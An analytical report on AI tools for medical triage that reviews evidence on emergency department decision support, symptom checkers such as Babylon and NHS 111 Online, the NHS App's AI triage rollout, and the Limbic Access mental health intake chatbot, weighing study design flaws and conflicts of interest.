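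The comparison has no control group, and the periods before and after the software was introduced differed in other ways. Each period lasted six months, so the two covered opposite halves of the year. The first department introduced the software in May 2021, so its "before" period included a pandemic winter and its "after" period included a summer. Staggered start dates reduce this problem a little, but with only three departments they cannot remove it. The researchers also did not establish whether patients' health improved.

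Much of the new system's safety depends on the roughly 12,400 additional patients in levels 4 and 5. Departments commonly send such patients to a fast-track area, where staff expect simple problems. If the software correctly recognised people who would soon go home, both patients and staff benefited. Comparing the proportion of these additional patients who needed admission with the proportion among level 4 and 5 patients in the previous six months would test this.

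Hospitals have a financial reason to welcome the shift. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million, mainly because they handled 9.6% more visits with the same buildings and staff. The gain falls to $0.9 million if every extra visit is assumed to cost the hospital as much as the average one. They credit shorter stays with making room for the extra patients. But after adjustment, the software accounted for a 5% cut in the typical stay, which makes room for about 5% more visits. By their own model, something else must explain nearly half of the growth. Levin works for Danaher, which owns TriageGO's manufacturer, Beckman Coulter.

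### Do nurses who agree more triage better?

Taylor and colleagues also grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the software. According to the news report *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), nurses with high agreement generally did better than the software alone would have, while nurses with low agreement always did worse.

This is evidence against completely automatic approval. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the software, so the high-agreement nurses must have improved on it by rejecting a few. They may still have accepted most of the others without much thought. A nurse could outperform the software by overriding it only for patients who look obviously very ill, while missing all its subtler errors.

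Good nurses would agree with the software more often even if they never looked at the screen, so their higher agreement doesn't show that nurses should agree more. Suppose there are only two acuity levels, the software is right for 80% of patients, and the nurses' errors are independent of the software's. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will match the software for 74% of patients, because both are right for 72% and both are wrong for 2%. A nurse who is right 60% of the time will match it for only 56%. The better nurse agrees more, although the software has influenced neither of them. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may simply have had more clinical skill.

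The nurses may also have seen different kinds of patients. A nurse who mostly sees sprained ankles will agree with the software more often than one who receives ambulances, and will make fewer serious mistakes. The news report describes the high-agreement nurses' advantage mainly as higher sensitivity, which a nurse can also gain by upgrading more patients.

The low-agreement nurses are more worrying because their changes made triage worse overall, even though they could see both the patient and the recommendation and had full authority to choose. Accepting every recommendation would have raised their results to the software's level, but it would have made the high-agreement nurses' results worse. A trial could separate the nurses' skill from the recommendation's influence by hiding the recommendation for a random half of patients, as the Copenhagen and Swedish dispatch trials did.

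### KATE, which checks the nurse's choice

KATE, made by the American company Mednition, predicts the ESI level itself instead of later events such as admission. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues trained it on records from two hospitals and tested it on 729 other records (*Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, 2020). KATE gave the correct level in 75.9% of cases, compared with 59.8% for the nurses who had seen the patients. At the important boundary between levels 2 and 3, KATE was right in 80% of cases and the nurses in 41.4%.

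Mednition paid for the study and employed nearly all of its authors, some on contract. The test also favoured KATE, because KATE had been trained on the same kind of judgement that was used to score it. Three clinicians decided the correct level for each test record from the written notes, whereas the nurses had assessed the patients in person. For the training data, the study's clinicians had reviewed 19,652 records, chosen because KATE's level differed from the nurse's, and changed the nurse's level in 59% of them. No nurse used KATE's output, so the study could not show whether it would change nurses' decisions.

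The main UMass Memorial hospital in Massachusetts introduced KATE in February 2023. The nurse assigns a level as usual, and an alert appears only if KATE's level is different, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program*. The alert points to information the nurse may not have, such as a weakened immune system in a patient who mentioned only a fever. It can also expose typing errors, such as a breathing rate of 18 entered as the heart rate. The nurse can keep the original level, for instance if the patient has explained that his heart always races in hospitals.

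Asking the nurse first protects the nurse's independent judgement and leaves a record of it. However, KATE does not prompt the nurse to look again when both give the same wrong level, such as level 3 for a patient who belongs in level 2.

Some UMass nurses had a habit like the one Dutch telephone assistants described. They gave patients a lower acuity level than their symptoms justified, to get them into a fast-moving area where a clinician would see them sooner. But these patients needed hours of care and clogged the area. The hospital's director of emergency medicine says KATE's alerts have ended the practice.

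The hospitals' own figures are encouraging but hard to interpret:

| Hospital | Measure | Before KATE | After KATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Memorial | Correct ESI level | 55% | 65% after nearly 18 months |
| Inspira Health, New Jersey | Under-triage of high-risk patients | 51.1% | 39.9% |

A later article, *Smarter Triage with AI in Emergency Departments*, puts the UMass figure at nearly 70%. If a level counts as "correct" when it matches KATE's recommendation, the increase shows only that nurses agree with KATE more. UMass also updated its use of ESI at about the same time. The Inspira figures come from a sponsored article, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign*, which reports that the hospitals also created two new nursing roles, one devoted to the sickest patients. Before KATE, Inspira's under-triage rate across all visits was 23.2%, about seven times the rate Sax and colleagues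 found, so Inspira must define under-triage much more broadly.

By February 2025, KATE was in use at 34 hospital sites with more than 1.5 million visits a year, according to a Mednition announcement on Business Wire. Each alert at these hospitals creates data on the nurse's first acuity level, KATE's level and the final level. Linking these data to patient outcomes would allow a proper test of how often nurses changed the level after an alert and how often the change was correct.

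Nurses' willingness to disagree may depend on what managers do with those data. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* reports that UMass staff initially feared the hospital would use KATE to punish mistakes, and that managers had to reassure the union. Inspira uses individual nurses' performance dashboards to plan their training. That could help an inexperienced nurse, but if the dashboard counts every departure from KATE as an error, the nurse's safest course is to accept its recommendations.

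### Nurse and model predictions at Mount Sinai

In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared nurses' predictions of admission with a model's for the same 46,912 visits to six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. For two months in 2024, 574 nurses recorded at the end of each triage whether they expected the patient to be admitted. The model was trained on earlier records. Its specificity and the bottom row are calculated here from the paper's other figures.

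| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 64.8% | 85.7% | 81.6% |
| Model, predicting admission at a risk of 30% or more | 70.8% | about 89% | 85.4% |
| Predicting that nobody is admitted | 0% | 100% | about 80% |

The model did better on both kinds of error, so its advantage did not come just from predicting admission more often. Because only about one patient in five was admitted, always predicting "no" would have been almost as accurate as the nurses, who were right 81.6% of the time.

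Nover and colleagues then combined the model's predictions with the nurses'. With a cut-off of 50%, the model was 86.7% accurate alone and 86.2% accurate with the nurse's answer added. They conclude that the nurses' predictions added nothing to the model's, at least for predicting admission, which is only a rough guide to urgency.

The model already used the nurse's ESI level and written triage notes, and the ESI level was one of its strongest predictors. The experiment therefore tested whether a nurse's second opinion improves a model that already uses the first, so the result does not prove that nurses have nothing to add. A fairer test of the nurse's contribution would remove the level and the notes from the model and measure how much its performance dropped.

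The method of combining votes was also crude. A patient counted as a predicted admission if more than half of the votes were in favour. When the nurse and the model had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so the nurse could veto the model's predicted admissions but could not add patients it had missed. The nurses could not record how confident they were, either. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they felt confident. Its authors suggested letting nurses overrule the tool only in those cases.

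### When an override improves the result

Nurses were overriding computer-generated acuity levels long before these products. *Effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* describes a Canadian program, eTRIAGE, that let nurses record a different level and give a reason, such as "impression of higher acuity". A hospital can use these reasons to learn which kinds of hunch tend to be right.

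In Taiwan, *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* found that triage levels predicted outcomes such as admission and emergency surgery better after experienced nurses changed them. Part of that improvement could be circular, since a child given a more urgent level may get more attention and treatment. But human judgement is also well suited to injured children, because a nurse can see how a child moves and behaves.

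The Swedish dispatchers in the MADLAD trial, by contrast, usually made a worse choice than the tool when they overrode it. They were choosing between patients they could not see, using much the same information as the tool. An override is more likely to help when the person making it has information the model lacks. But the low-agreement nurses in Taylor and colleagues' study show that seeing the patient is not enough, because the nurse must also judge correctly how much weight to give the new information.

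It also helps if nurses know that the decision is theirs, because a nurse who thinks the software will be blamed for a mistake has less reason to check it. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports a 2025 survey of nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai that were piloting a system that recommends an acuity level. In another Chinese study, *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, the nurses interviewed understood the benefits and risks of such tools but were vague about their own responsibility when using one.

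### Language models and newer trials

Language models can read free text that older triage software has to reduce to codes. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) gave a language model a search tool that retrieved triage guidelines and similar past cases before the model chose an acuity level. In their Hong Kong records, the model's levels matched patients' later outcomes somewhat better than the nurses' first ratings did. Wong and Wong suggest running the model alongside the nurse to flag disagreements, much as KATE does.

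In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, a simpler task: choosing the more urgent of two children from their notes. It chose correctly 73% of the time across 228,104 visits, where guessing would give 50%, and did better when the two children were further apart in urgency. Those easier pairs matter least, since a nurse rarely needs help to see that a child struggling to breathe is more urgent than one with a cut finger. Larger and newer models may well be more accurate.

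These studies used past records, as did *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), which tested several language models on 39,375 Greek patients. No nurse acted on the output, so none of the three can show whether nurses would catch a model's errors or adopt them. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* (Hong, Crowder and colleagues) reviewed 40 studies of AI support for triage published up to April 2026 and describes its effect on patients as poorly defined. The review found that generative models tend to over-triage. It also found that clinicians prefer short written explanations to technical charts, which supports TriageGO's approach. However, a trial would have to check whether a fluent explanation makes a wrong level more convincing.

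Prospective studies of other kinds of software are only partly reassuring. In *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm*, the mis-triage rate for critically ill patients was 0.9% with machine-learning support and 1.2% with the usual system. This difference is plausible but small.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* reports a much larger effect. It randomised 18,000 adults at one hospital to triage with a system from the company Infermedica, with ESI or with the Manchester Triage System, a scale common in Europe. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the Infermedica system than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39, interval 0.32 to 0.47). With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval this narrow implies roughly 150 deaths with Infermedica and 370 with Manchester. These figures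 are hard to believe, because a general emergency department where 6% of patients die before leaving would be extraordinary, and better sorting alone is unlikely to prevent more than half of the deaths. The study concludes that it could not firmly establish cause and effect.

Sibilio and colleagues plan to first address a weakness in nearly all of this research, the lack of a trustworthy way to determine the correct triage level. In seven Swiss departments, trained experts will watch triage as it happens and record the correct level and the reason for any mistake, before anyone knows the patient's outcome. The team will then use these observations to develop a support tool for nurses, and expects final results in 2029.

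## Symptom checkers and online triage

Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask people about their symptoms and suggest possible causes, where to get care, or both. A nurse in an emergency department who doubts the software can look at the patient, but symptom checkers don't allow this. Patients enter their own answers, which a clinician may never see unless the result leads to a booking.

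Online triage has no call handler to hear how the patient sounds, probe an awkward answer, or pass the case to a clinician because the result feels wrong. An online form would not have conveyed William Mead's crying. A patient whose breathing is laboured, but who wouldn't call it "fighting for breath", selects "no" and moves on to the next question.

Patients who answer triage questions online can reread them, and no call handler can repeat a question until they change their answer. Online triage may also suit people who are too embarrassed to talk to a health professional, as patient advisers suggested to Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019), in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. Their review covered 27 studies and appeared soon after England launched NHS 111 Online. It found that algorithms tended to be more cautious than health professionals,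 but that the evidence on safety was weak.

### How Babylon's checker chose an answer

Britain's best-known symptom checker came from Babylon Health, a London company. Babylon also ran GP at Hand, an NHS practice that offered video appointments and, when necessary, clinic visits. The practice had become the NHS's fifth largest by the time Undark published *Medical Advice From a Bot*.

Users typed their main symptom into a chatbot, which asked about related ones. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the model behind a new version. Medical experts built a network linking diseases, symptoms and risk factors, with estimates of how common each disease was and how often it caused each symptom. The program used the user's answers to calculate how likely each disease was. It then asked whichever question would do most to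 confirm or rule out the disease under consideration.

The program chose among six recommendations, from calling an ambulance to self-care. It picked the one with the lowest expected harm, and counted over-triage as less harmful than under-triage. In an invented example, a man's answers leave a 2% chance of a heart attack and a 98% chance of a strained muscle. Self-care for a heart attack scores 1,000 points of harm, and hospital for a strained muscle scores 5. The expected harm is 20 points for self-care (2% of 1,000) and 4.9 for hospital (98% of 5), so the program would recommend hospital.

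If he misunderstands two questions and the calculated chance of a heart attack drops to 0.3%, self-care scores 3 points and hospital about 5, so the program now recommends self-care. As a safeguard, Babylon added fixed rules that gave an urgent result for certain "red-flag" combinations of symptoms, but these rules also depended on the user reporting the symptoms.

### The contest with seven doctors

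On 27 June 2018, at an event at the Royal College of Physicians, Babylon claimed that its software could diagnose common diseases as well as human doctors. The claim relied on a study by Razzaki and colleagues, in which GPs played patients from 100 written cases. Each simulated patient consulted the software and several of the seven participating doctors. An independent doctor set a range of acceptable triage advice for each case, and advice counted as safe if it was at least as urgent as the least urgent option in that range.

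The checker's advice was safe in 97.0% of cases, compared with an average of 93.1% for the doctors. It fell within the acceptable range in 90.0% of cases, compared with 90.5%. But with only three unsafe results in 100 cases, the checker's true rate of unsafe advice could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, a range that includes the doctors' average of about 7%.

In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) argued that Babylon's study did not show that its symptom checker could outperform doctors in any realistic situation. They thought it might even do "significantly worse" (MobiHealthNews, *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*).

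Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, had already raised detailed objections, including that one doctor did far worse at diagnosis than the others, who without that doctor beat the checker on all three diagnostic measures. This objection doesn't affect the triage result, because excluding that doctor raises the doctors' average for safety only to 93.7%.

Two of his other objections matter more for triage. The cases included only conditions the checker already covered, which excluded pregnancy, skin problems and childhood illness. A medically trained person also entered the answers, and a GP knows which details matter and can translate a vague complaint into terms the program recognises.

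Razzaki and colleagues chose GPs to play the patients because they wanted accurate answers more than realism. Actors had played the patients in a study of an earlier version, and the researchers suspected that those who strayed from the written cases had lowered the doctors' and nurses' scores, according to IE University's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*. But real patients also differ from textbook cases. The 2018 study tested how well the model reasoned from good information, and left out the hardest part of online triage, which is getting that information from someone who is ill and has no medical training.

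### Safety complaints and the regulator

David Watkins, an NHS cancer consultant, repeatedly tested Babylon's public chatbot and posted videos of the results under the name Dr Murphy. Undark describes one test in which he entered the details of a 59-year-old female smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack. For a man with the same details, it also raised the possibility of serious heart problems and recommended an emergency department or an ambulance. The results of a model like Babylon's can differ in this way if it uses a lower rate of heart disease for women, but a woman with these symptoms still needs someone to rule out a heart attack.

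Watkins told Pulse that he first raised concerns in 2017 and asked for a meeting with Babylon and the authorities in May 2018, but got no acknowledgement. When he went public in February 2020, Babylon accused him of "2,400 Twitter troll tests". It said a panel of its senior clinicians had investigated his concerns and found 20 genuine errors, which it had fixed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for ‘2,400 Twitter troll tests’*. Watkins put the number of full tests at 800 or 900.

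Babylon said that Watkins had raised concerns about fewer than 100 of the 2,400 tests and that its own panel had found 20 errors. The panel had therefore upheld more than a fifth of his complaints, though the errors amounted to less than 1% of all the tests. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot failed ordinary users, because Watkins was looking for dangerous mistakes.

In December 2020, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, told Watkins in a letter that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share" (Lintern, 2021, *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*). But the MHRA said that several of the issues fell outside its remit and that confidentiality prevented it from discussing any investigation. Babylon replied that the regulator had made no public statement about the product's safety and had imposed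 no penalty.

In its *Freedom of Information request on records of correspondence from doctors*, the MHRA reported that it had also received very few incident reports about medical software from other health professionals, and that these generally did not concern symptom checkers. This is weak evidence of safety, because a doctor who treats a heart attack may not know that an app had told the patient it was probably a panic attack.

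Babylon's clinicians wrote and reviewed test cases while the chatbot was being developed and investigated complaints after people had used it, but users generally reached a clinician only if they booked an appointment or sought care elsewhere. According to Medical Brief, Babylon's terms stated that the chatbot's responses were not medical advice. The chatbot still told people where to seek care and how soon.

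Babylon collapsed in 2023, when its British business went into administration, and another company, eMed, took over GP at Hand. Babylon failed for financial reasons, so this did not settle the dispute about safety.

### Chloe Ellis

NHS 111 Online asks patients the NHS Pathways questions directly, starting with those that check for the most serious dangers. A clinician then calls some users back, but the program sends others straight to a hospital or another service.

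On 31 August 2024, Chloe Ellis used it to report chest pain, back pain and breathlessness. She also entered that she took an oral contraceptive, which can raise the risk of blood clots. The algorithm identified a possible pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. It advised her to go to an emergency department but did not mention the possible clot.

Staff at Dewsbury District Hospital could not see Chloe Ellis's online assessment and did not ask what medicines she took. They diagnosed a viral illness and sent her home, where she collapsed on 3 September. She died later that day. In *Chloe Ellis*, the coroner (Longstaff, 2025) found that she would probably have survived if staff had learned about her contraceptive, because they would have given her blood-thinning medication and done tests that revealed the clot.

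In this case the algorithm was right, but the clinicians reached the wrong conclusion without knowing about its result. Hospitals can get access to NHS 111 Online results, but the West Yorkshire Integrated Care Board, which pays for local services, had not arranged this for the hospital trust. Longstaff asked the board to act, saying the assessment could serve as a failsafe when staff take a poor history.

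Sharing the result would have been the most direct remedy, though staff would still have had to read it. The program could also give patients a short list of facts to show at the hospital. NHS 111 has a reason not to mention a suspected embolism, since most people with chest pain don't have one, but that reason doesn't apply to a line such as "tell staff that you take an oral contraceptive".

### Under-triage from 2% to 17.2%

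The most recent review of how these tools perform with real patients is Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, published in October. After screening 1,428 records, they found only four eligible studies. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but each study measured something different:

| Country | Patients | What counted as under-triage | Rate |
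|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 877 | Any result less urgent than a nurse's | 17.2% |
| Canada | 581 | An urgent problem missed, with potential for harm, judged against a doctor's triage | 2% |
| Netherlands | 126 | App advised against calling a doctor when a nurse advised it | 11% |
| United States | 16 who went to an emergency department | Tool had not recommended emergency care | 12.5% |

The Finnish study shows how much the definition matters. The tool gave 151 people a less urgent result than the nurse did, but the researchers classed as unsafe only the 21 results where a nurse had judged the problem urgent and the tool had not. That is 2.4% of patients, close to the Canadian rate. A supplier could truthfully advertise the tool as 97.6% safe, even though by the broader definition it under-triages one patient in six.

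Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of the studies and found an under-triage rate of 5%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 92%. They rightly warn against treating this estimate as a summary of the tools' safety. The Dutch figure is especially uncertain because the comparison with a nurse covered only 126 of 4,456 respondents.

No study reported serious harm caused by the tools, but none looked for it systematically. None checked whether the tools were less accurate for particular groups, such as older people or ethnic minorities. All four tools used fixed rules or decision trees. No study of a machine-learning or generative tool qualified for the review, so the review's results may not apply to the newer products that GP practices are buying.

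### Who reads an online request to a GP?

Patients in England submitted 8.3 million online requests to GP practices in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. Many of these requests arrive in an inbox, where a receptionist or doctor decides what happens next. Some practices use products such as Klinik, Visiba and Patchs, which can sort requests by urgency or suggest a response. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, a plan for a national evaluation, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) say that humans still review the final decisions and that fully automated triage is not widespread.

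At least one product leaves little opportunity for that review. Rapid Health's Smart Triage instantly assesses patients' symptoms and lets them book an appointment in the NHS App, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. Previously, practices typically triaged such requests within 24 hours. Now the first clinician to consider the case may be the one at the appointment. That clinician can correct a mistaken assessment of the illness, but by then the patient may already have waited too long.

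Human review adds a delay, so a seriously ill patient who is immediately booked in for the same afternoon may be safer than one whose request is not read until the next morning. The BMA, the doctors' trade union, told the government and NHS England in November 2025 that online tools should handle only non-urgent requests. It wanted patients who needed urgent triage to telephone or visit the practice, and practices to be able to switch the tool off briefly when overwhelmed.

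Patients don't always know which of their symptoms are urgent. A form can block someone who reports crushing chest pain and direct them to ring 999, but it cannot reliably stop someone who describes a heart attack as indigestion. A clinician needs to read that patient's request soon, including the patient's own words, because a clinician who reads only an AI summary will struggle to notice anything the summary left out.

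### AI triage in the NHS App

In July 2026 the government and NHS England announced that AI triage would reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users of the NHS App by April 2028. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either gives clinicians information to help them prioritise the case or directs the patient to a service such as a GP, pharmacy, emergency department or self-care. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in other ways.

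The announcement does not say whether a clinician will check the cases that the tool directs elsewhere. In an NHS England blog post, *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, Clow and Hope (2026) promise that AI-assisted triage "will include clinical review". HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reports that in the first pilot, at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership in Sussex, a clinician reviewed the AI's summary before the practice contacted the patient.

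But Clow and Hope also describe a prototype in which a fictional patient, Alex, reports a cough that has lasted four weeks. Within a few minutes, the app asks him questions, refers him for tests and invites him to book them. The post mentions no clinician at that point. This is an early prototype rather than a policy, and a prompt referral may be what Alex needs. The greater risk is to a patient whom the app wrongly sends to a pharmacy. If clinicians review only requests for GP appointments, they will miss that patient, just as clinicians who validate ambulance calls miss callers whom NHS Pathways has sent home.

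The only published evidence from the pilot is a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the telephone. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they simply moved from the telephone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. A shorter queue helps people who need to ring, but it is not a measure of safety.

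NHS England mainly argues that high demand will persist and that "the money isn't there" to meet it in the old ways, as Clow told Pulse in *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. Delays in reaching a GP are also dangerous, and comparing the tool with a perfect service would be unrealistic, so this is a fair argument for trying it, though a weaker one for setting a national deadline before publishing the error rate.

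In a Health Foundation survey of 8,000 patients and 2,000 NHS staff, 49% said they would use the feature. The foundation wants a wider strategy for AI in the health service that sets out the safeguards needed. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to research for a national commission on healthcare AI thought the current regulatory framework was not enough to ensure safety and performance.

Shaw and colleagues expect to finish their evaluation in January 2027, more than a year before the national deadline. They will examine the risks of putting AI triage in the app and propose ways to monitor it. They note that nobody has settled how providers, developers and regulators would share responsibility if the software acted alone.

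Wealden Ridge is also taking part in a separate study of Visiba's triage tool, described by the University of Oxford. The tool adds a score for the complexity of the patient's health problems, calculated from their medical record. This addresses a weakness of symptom questions, and a clinician in the study still makes the triage decision. Someone at Visiba suggested that the work might eventually allow "safely automating some clinical pathways". The study's stated aims are to measure waiting times, continuity of care and value for money. To justify automation, the team would also need to record how often clinicians changed the urgency, in which direction, and what happened to those patients.

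### Asking a general chatbot

Many people skip the health service's tools and ask a general chatbot, with no clinician involved. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this use of chatbots in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. They concluded that chatbots gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers, and that people were better off searching online or using their own judgement.

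The chatbots did well when they worked through the written cases alone. They did much worse with real people, as Blackburn reports in the BMA's magazine *The Doctor*. They did better when another chatbot played the patient than when a real person did, so a simulated patient is a poor substitute for a real one. Babylon's 2018 study had the same weakness because GPs played the patients.

The study used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old. Newer models are much more capable and may be better at prompting users for missing details. But the old models already did well on the written cases, so higher scores on such cases would not show that the problem is solved.

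Written cases can still expose errors in the triage itself. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two patient-facing language-model tools on 10,030 emergency department cases. One tool used only a prompt, and the other also used a set of triage rules.

| | Prompt only | Prompt and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acuity level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage, all patients | 13.1% | 29.8% |
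| Under-triage, patients who belonged in level 1 | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Level 1 patients placed in level 3 or lower | 1.9% | 45.1% |

Any error in triaging level 1 patients counts as under-triage. The prompt-only tool usually put them in level 2, where they would still be seen quickly. The tool with rules put nearly half of them in level 3 or lower, with patients who can normally wait.

The rules did make the second tool more consistent. When the researchers ran 40 cases 20 times each, it gave each case the same acuity level every time, while the prompt-only tool gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average. A patient who got a wrong answer from the tool with rules and asked again for reassurance would probably have got the same answer.

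## Conversational AI intake in mental health services

Some mental health services use a chatbot to ask new patients the first questions, but a clinician should still assess everyone the service accepts. The most studied chatbot is Limbic Access. About 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services use it, according to NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). These services treat common problems such as depression and anxiety in England, and patients can refer themselves without seeing a GP.

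### From the website to the first appointment

Limbic Access opens as a chat window on the service's website. It checks the patient's age and GP's location, then collects the details needed for a referral. Patients can stop there, but *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 97% go on to answer clinical questions. They describe their symptoms in their own words and fill in standard questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression, including one about thoughts of death or self-harm, and the GAD-7 has seven about anxiety.

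The current version also predicts what kind of problem the patient has. A machine-learning model ranks eight diagnostic categories by probability, and the chatbot adds more specific questionnaires for the top two. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the report the clinician then receives. It starts with the patient's risk level, followed by the two most likely problems, and later gives what the patient considers the main problem.

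According to NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025), the clinician usually speaks to the patient by telephone for 45 to 60 minutes, then decides what the problem is and how to treat it. The national manual does not allow services to label the problem before this conversation. Some areas nevertheless let patients start digital therapy without having the conversation.

In an invented example, a man tells an intake chatbot that his heart races on buses. The model ranks panic disorder as the most likely diagnosis and generalised anxiety second. Two weeks later, a clinician asks when the problem started, and the man says someone attacked him on a bus last year. That suggests post-traumatic stress disorder, which needs different treatment. A clinician who asked only about panic attacks might have agreed with the model's ranking.

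A clinician is much more likely to notice such an error during a long conversation than when accepting a result on a screen. Clinicians give the chatbot's report less attention than the conversation. Limbic told NICE that 38 clinicians spent an average of 1 minute 53 seconds on the chatbot's information.

### Who refers themselves

Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, examined whether the chatbot brought more people into treatment services. They compared 14 services that introduced it with 14 that did not, using about 129,400 referrals from before and after the change. NICE gives the main results:

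| Change in referrals | Services with the chatbot | Services without it |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | +15% | +6% |
| Asian patients | +39% | +8% |
| Black patients | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary patients | +179% | −5% |

The comparison services also had online forms, so the option of applying online does not explain the difference. Some patients said they liked not having to talk to a person. This fits with *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, in which bisexual and gender minority interviewees preferred to refer themselves because it was more anonymous and they feared being judged.

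The services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may have made other improvements at the same time. The figure for non-binary patients probably starts from a small number. More referrals don't necessarily mean more people get better. Wigmore reports that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing who wrote a commentary on the study, wanted further research on whether better access leads to good treatment for everyone.

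All six of the study's authors list Limbic as an affiliation. Some of the researchers on Rollwage and colleagues' study developed and sold the chatbot, and Mircea and colleagues' study also came from Limbic. NICE said that these ties did not invalidate the findings but made independent research important.

### Shorter assessments and higher recovery rates

Rollwage and colleagues followed 64,862 patients at nine services run by one provider, Everyturn, between November 2021 and August 2022. A third used the chatbot, and the rest came by telephone, web form, GP referral or another route. The last column compares the 686 chatbot users who skipped some or all of the clinical questions with those who answered them.

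| | Other routes | All chatbot users | Chatbot users without full clinical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 54.4 min | 41.6 min | 52.8 min |
| Wait for assessment | 17.4 days | 15.2 days | 20.2 days |
| Dropped out | 26.7% | 21.9% | No significant difference |
| Treatment level changed | 10.5% | 5.8% | No significant difference |
| Recovered by the end of treatment | 27.4% | 58.0% | 46.9% |

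The time saving depends on the clinical answers, since assessments without them were almost as long as those for patients from other routes. Clinicians may not have worked faster, because Everyturn used the chatbot's scores to decide how long each appointment should be and gave milder cases shorter ones. A service that used a rival chatbot, the Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, booked 91% of patients who completed its questions into 30-minute appointments instead of the usual 60.

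Appointments got shorter at these two providers, although clinical experts told NICE that services would use any time saved for better conversations. Shorter appointments may be fine for a patient with mild depression, but they also give the clinician less time to notice if the scores are misleading.

The difference in recovery is too large to credit to a better referral form. Chatbot users who had not given full clinical answers recovered far more often than patients from other routes, although their clinicians had little or no extra information. This difference accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap. Only 153 of these chatbot users finished treatment, so their true recovery rate could be from about 39% to 55%, but even the lower figure is well above the 27.4% for other routes. Most likely, people who choose to use a chatbot are different from those who don't.

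Rollwage and colleagues think such a selection effect is highly unlikely because, in another of their studies, recovery rates rose across whole services that adopted the chatbot, compared with similar services that did not. That is a good argument that the chatbot brings some benefit, but it does not show that the benefit is anywhere near 30 percentage points.

The adjustment for severity was also weak. Questionnaire scores from the time of referral were missing for most patients in the comparison group, so the analysis used the level of treatment the clinician had chosen as the measure of severity. If a clinician wrongly gave a severely depressed patient a low level of treatment, the analysis counted that patient as a mild case.

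### Why treatment changed less often

Among patients who finished treatment, 5.8% of chatbot users had switched to a more intensive or less intensive treatment, compared with 10.5% of other patients. Rollwage and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians more often chose the right initial treatment for chatbot users. Limbic also cited the difference to NICE as evidence of accurate assessment, but NICE's reviewers disregarded it because their evaluation ended at the first assessment.

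Patients may change treatment even when the first decision was sound. Talking Therapies often starts with a less intensive treatment, such as guided self-help, and offers more if that does not work. Chatbot users recovered twice as often, so fewer of them would have needed to change treatment even if their clinicians' first decisions were no better.

Fewer changes could also mean that staff questioned the first decision less. A therapist who sees a full set of scores in the record may trust the original choice for too long. However, staff in this study had hardly any suggestion to defer to. Nearly all the published evidence concerns an older version of Limbic Access. Rollwage and colleagues describe the information it supplied as fairly generic, covering mainly depression, general anxiety and daily functioning.

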